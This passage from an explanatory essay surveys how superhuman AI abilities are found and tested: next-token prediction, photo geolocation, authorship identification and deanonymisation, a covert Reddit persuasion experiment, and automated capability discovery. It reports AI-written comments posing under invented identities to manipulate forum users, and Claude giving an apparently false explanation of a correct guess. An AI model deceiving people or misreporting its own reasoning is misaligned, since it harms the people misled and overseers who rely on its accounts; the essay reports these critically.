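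This dispute is mostly about the value of the work, which is separate from the ability needed to produce it. Even if De Toffoli and Duede persuade everyone to stop calling the Riemann library a proof, it will still be something no mathematician had produced since 1859. Similarly, a clear explanation of a familiar theorem may be very useful to thousands of students without showing that its author can prove anything new.

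What people value affects which task an evaluator chooses to test. A system may be superhuman at finding proofs that Lean accepts and worse than an ordinary lecturer at giving mathematicians insight. For the second task, the right measure is what mathematicians learn, so a system that teaches them nothing fails the test.

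## Finding abilities that nobody thought to test

Every test so far begins with a task that somebody chose. An ability that would be easy to measure can go unnoticed because nobody thought to test it. Sometimes no benchmark exists for it, or a benchmark has scores for models but none for people. The skill may also be one that nobody practises, so there are no experts to compare a system with.

*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Newman, 2025) suggests looking at tasks that evolution did not shape the brain to do, because machines tend to overtake people easily at them. A cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Everyone knows that computers are good at arithmetic because people have always needed it. Other tasks may be just as unnatural for people but not useful enough for anyone to have tried them.

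### Guessing the next word

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 learns by predicting text one *token* at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. A chatbot uses the same skill in every reply, because it writes by predicting and choosing one token after another.

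Until 2022, hardly anyone had fairly compared language models with people at next-token prediction. A 2020 presentation had claimed that people were much better at it than GPT-3. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) traced the presentation's estimate of human performance to an earlier study in which people had only rated how human some sentences sounded. That study had fitted a curve to the ratings and extended it far beyond the data.

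Shlegeris and colleagues built a game to measure directly how well people predict the next token. Sixty people, from their laboratory and a Facebook group, each saw part of a web page and guessed the next token, then saw the right token and guessed the one after it. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. A model less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3 beat every player. Practice hardly helped, as the seven people who each made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

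People might have done badly because they were not used to tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. They could not tell how much of the original gap was due to the unfamiliar format, because counting only whole words also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

A good predictor also has to judge how likely the other tokens are, but nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities. In a second game, 54 people therefore compared two tokens at a time. Suppose someone thinks "mat" is twice as likely as "floor" and four times as likely as "chair", and that no other token is possible. Their probability for "mat" must be 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or 57%. Using a sample of such comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that people were worse at this than the smallest version of GPT-2.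 This is weaker evidence than the first game because the second game covered only 120 passages, some players found the scoring confusing, and people who predict language well may still be bad at stating probabilities.

GPT-2's ability to predict the next word drew little notice, partly because readers judged the model by its writing, which was worse than people's. Prediction is a different skill from writing, because a writer needs only one good continuation while a predictor has to weigh all of them. For example, predicting what follows "She was born in" requires knowing how often each town comes next.

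*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge than people do. That is probably part of the explanation. The models were still better at the stated task, but the result is poor evidence that they understood language better than people do.

### Where a photograph was taken

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. According to heise's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*, the announcement described how the model could reason about images but did not explicitly mention working out where a photo was taken. Users found this ability almost at once, and BGR's *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (2025) reported the trend the next day. TechSpot notes that GPT-4o, released eleven months earlier, could already do this to some extent.

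Later that month the journalist Kelsey Piper showed o3 a picture of a beach, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in California. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* tests whether this was a trick. It used mirrored screenshots of old personal photographs that were not online, because screenshots remove hidden location data. o3 correctly placed one photograph, of some rocks and a home-made flag, near Gorak Shep in Nepal. But it placed a photograph of a Michigan house in Minnesota, and guessed the Pacific Northwest from a close-up of the same house's lawn.

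Unlike next-word prediction, working out where a photo was taken is a task with human experts. In the online game GeoGuessr, players see a random place in Google Street View and mark their guess on a map. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) reports that o3 narrowly outscored Sam Patterson, who ranked just below the game's top division. Patterson's guess was closer in three of the five rounds, but o3 won the other two by larger margins. Five rounds are far too few to show which of them was better.

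Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, ran a larger test in 2026 with 200 photographs. The median error of o3's location guesses was 83 kilometres. It was 102 kilometres with the long set of instructions that Piper had developed, which many people had credited for the earlier results. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, had median errors of 163 and 157 kilometres, so an ability found in one model may be weaker in its successors. The test took Goedecke about six hours and cost $15, but he found nobody who had run a similar one when the instructions were famous.

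The best human players still seem to be ahead of AI models at GeoGuessr. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the game's world finals. A guess d kilometres off scores roughly 5,000 × e^(−10d/14,917) points. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to an error of 207 kilometres. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to an error of 70 kilometres.

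The conditions differed for players and models. Players had one minute and a map, while models could take up to 40 steps but had to give coordinates without a map. Taking the better of two guesses also favours the players. The 23 models did not include GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, so the gap may have closed.

Many models also scored badly because they left some locations unanswered. On 80 other locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 on the ones it answered. GPT-5.4 answered all 80 and averaged 4,221. GPT-5.2 may have skipped the hardest places, but its overall score clearly understates how well it can locate photographs.

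### Who wrote a text

Piper also gives each new model some of her unpublished writing and asks who wrote it. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a draft column. It also identified her as the author of a school progress report, a film review and an essay she had written 15 years earlier to apply to college. The result was the same on a friend's computer and through Anthropic's programming interface, where the model had no access to her account details.

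One reader suggested that Claude might name Piper because she was known for playing this guessing game. But Stevens (2026), a much less prominent blogger, reported on 18 April in *Claude knows who you are* that Claude reliably identified him too. When Piper tried texts by friends who had published little, Claude failed to identify them, though it sometimes named other people in the same circle.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this properly, using 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public, so the models could not have memorised them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, without searching the web or seeing a list of candidates. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit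 comments.

The models can identify people whose writing is familiar to them. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate how familiar it was with each reviewer, from 0 to 3. It named the correct reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3, and for none of those by people it rated 0.

Subject matter, as well as style, can help a model identify who wrote a paper. In a separate test on 34 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 saw only five keywords for each paper and named two researchers working on the problem. At least one of the two had written the paper 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When the model read the full text and guessed who had written it, it was right 76% of the time.

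Desai and colleagues compared the models only with each other, not with people. A senior researcher might recognise the prose of a surprising number of colleagues, though probably not of thousands of reviewers. An evaluator could test this by giving researchers some of the reviews and the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, and asking who wrote each one. With that list, Fable 5.2 was right 76% of the time, although the list included the right name for only 84% of the reviews.

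Identifying someone from a whole online profile is a different task, and people can already do it. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the names and links from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News. An AI agent that could search the web correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues but might need hours, while the agent takes minutes and costs a few dollars. The agent is therefore superhuman in speed and cost, but it may not be able to work out anything that a person couldn't.

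### A secret test of persuasion

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a mark called a delta. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there.

According to The Decoder, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. Live Science reports that some of the accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a domestic violence counsellor or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another AI system read users' profiles so that the comments could appeal to them personally. The AI comments were reportedly three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to PC Gamer.

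People on the forum apparently did not notice the experiment. According to Dataconomy, no one in the community flagged the accounts, and the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. Reddit's automatic spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts, according to a 404 Media report reproduced by Administrata. These filters can detect suspicious accounts, but they don't measure persuasion. Anyone could have counted the deltas during the four months, but nobody had a reason to compare these accounts with others.

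The main ethical objection was that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent. They had also deceived forum users with invented identities and broken the forum's rules on undisclosed AI. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. The moderators argued that the experiment was unnecessary because OpenAI had studied persuasion using the forum's existing posts without involving its users. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the researchers decided not to publish.

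The result is therefore hard to check. The raw counts give 7.7 deltas per 100 comments. If that were three to six times the human rate, human comments would earn between 1.3 and 2.6 per 100, but the draft's ratio may be based on a different set of comments. Willison also notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025) that researchers reviewed the AI's comments before posting them, so the comments were not entirely the AI's work.

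Even if the numbers are right, the comparison is unfair. The AI could invent whatever life story suited its argument, while most people on the forum presumably wrote as themselves. The AI was also compared with ordinary commenters, not the most persuasive ones. And a delta shows only that somebody changed their mind, which can happen even when the argument is wrong. The experiment is weak evidence that AI in 2025 could argue more persuasively than the forum's typical user, and no evidence about how it compares with the best human persuaders.

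### Searching on purpose

Users found the photograph and authorship abilities by playing with new models. An evaluator can search more systematically by collecting cases where a system is right and nobody can explain how. The system's own explanation may not help. For example, Claude justified one of its correct guesses about Piper by saying that effective altruists love the film she had reviewed, but Piper doubts that they do.

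Most unexplained successes will have an ordinary cause, such as a location stored in an image file, so the evaluator should rule out such causes first. Patterson put false coordinates in some of his files, and o3 detected that they did not match the scene. If no ordinary cause explains the success, the next step is to build a test with many new items, as Desai and colleagues did for authorship.

Users mostly try things they find useful or entertaining, but AI models can propose a wider range of tests. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one model as a scientist and another as its subject, though the same model can fill both roles. The scientist looks at a sample of earlier tasks, invents a new one, and writes code to score it. If the new task is too similar to an existing one, the scientist drops it. Otherwise the subject attempts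 the task several times, and the system records an ability if the subject consistently succeeds or a weakness if it consistently fails.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 distinct tasks at about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to reverse a sentence, capitalise its words and replace "dog" with "cat". About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not run out of tasks.

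Human reviewers considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic judge's marks mostly matched theirs, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement, but were slightly too generous. Agreement was lower on the tasks people found very difficult, where superhuman ability is most likely to appear.

An example that Lu and colleagues give of surprising spatial reasoning shows why someone should check the successes. The task was to identify a solid from three views. Read literally, the front view is 7 units high (a 4-unit square with a 3-unit-high triangle on top), but the side view gives the whole solid a height of 5 units, so no solid fits both. GPT-4o answered that it was a pyramid, and Lu and colleagues present this as a success.

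Another way to search is to predict recorded facts from data that don't seem to contain them. Researchers found this way that networks could tell a patient's sex from photographs of the retina and their recorded race from X-rays. An evaluator doesn't have to guess which kinds of recording will predict which facts. If a hospital keeps 20 kinds of recording, such as voice samples and heart traces, and 50 facts about each patient, a program can try all 1,000 pairs.

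### Fifty false alarms in a thousand tests

Suppose an evaluator tests all 1,000 combinations at the 5% significance level. Even if none of the recordings contains information about any of the facts, about 50 tests on average will look successful by chance. This average holds even if the tests are related, though the false alarms may then come in clusters.

Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 abilities are real and that each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The evaluator then repeats the successful tests on patients who were not in the first sample. These are the average results:

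| | Real abilities | False candidates | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Pass the first test | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Pass again on a fresh sample | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |

The fresh sample removes 95% of the false alarms because a combination that scored well by chance once is no more likely than any other to do so again. It also misses some of the real abilities, but the evaluator can avoid most of that loss by using larger samples, since only 65 candidates remain. A second round as large as the first would give each candidate a sample about 15 times as large. That would detect nearly all of the 16 real abilities, even if the evaluator accepted only results that chance would produce once in 1,000 tests, a threshold that would leave an average of only 0.05 false alarms.

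The evaluator must keep the second sample separate until the first round is over, and should report the scores from the second sample. The first-round scores are too high on average, because luck helped some candidates pass. The second sample should also come from other hospitals, to catch programs that only recognise a particular scanner.

### Measuring people on the same task

The candidates that pass are real abilities, but they may not be superhuman. To find out, researchers need people to attempt the same items with the same information, time to practise and a reason to try. Someone who had never watched a good GeoGuessr player might have thought that no human could recognise Piper's beach.

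Newman suggests calling a system superhuman at an exam if no person could do better, even after careful preparation. This is a sensible definition of "better than the best expert", but nobody can test everyone. For a skill that people have never practised, an evaluator could recruit people who are good at similar tasks, train them for several weeks and pay them for correct answers. The result would apply only to people with that much training. The players in Shlegeris and colleagues' study had a few hours of practice at most, so their scores are weak evidence of how well someone could predict the next word after years of practice.
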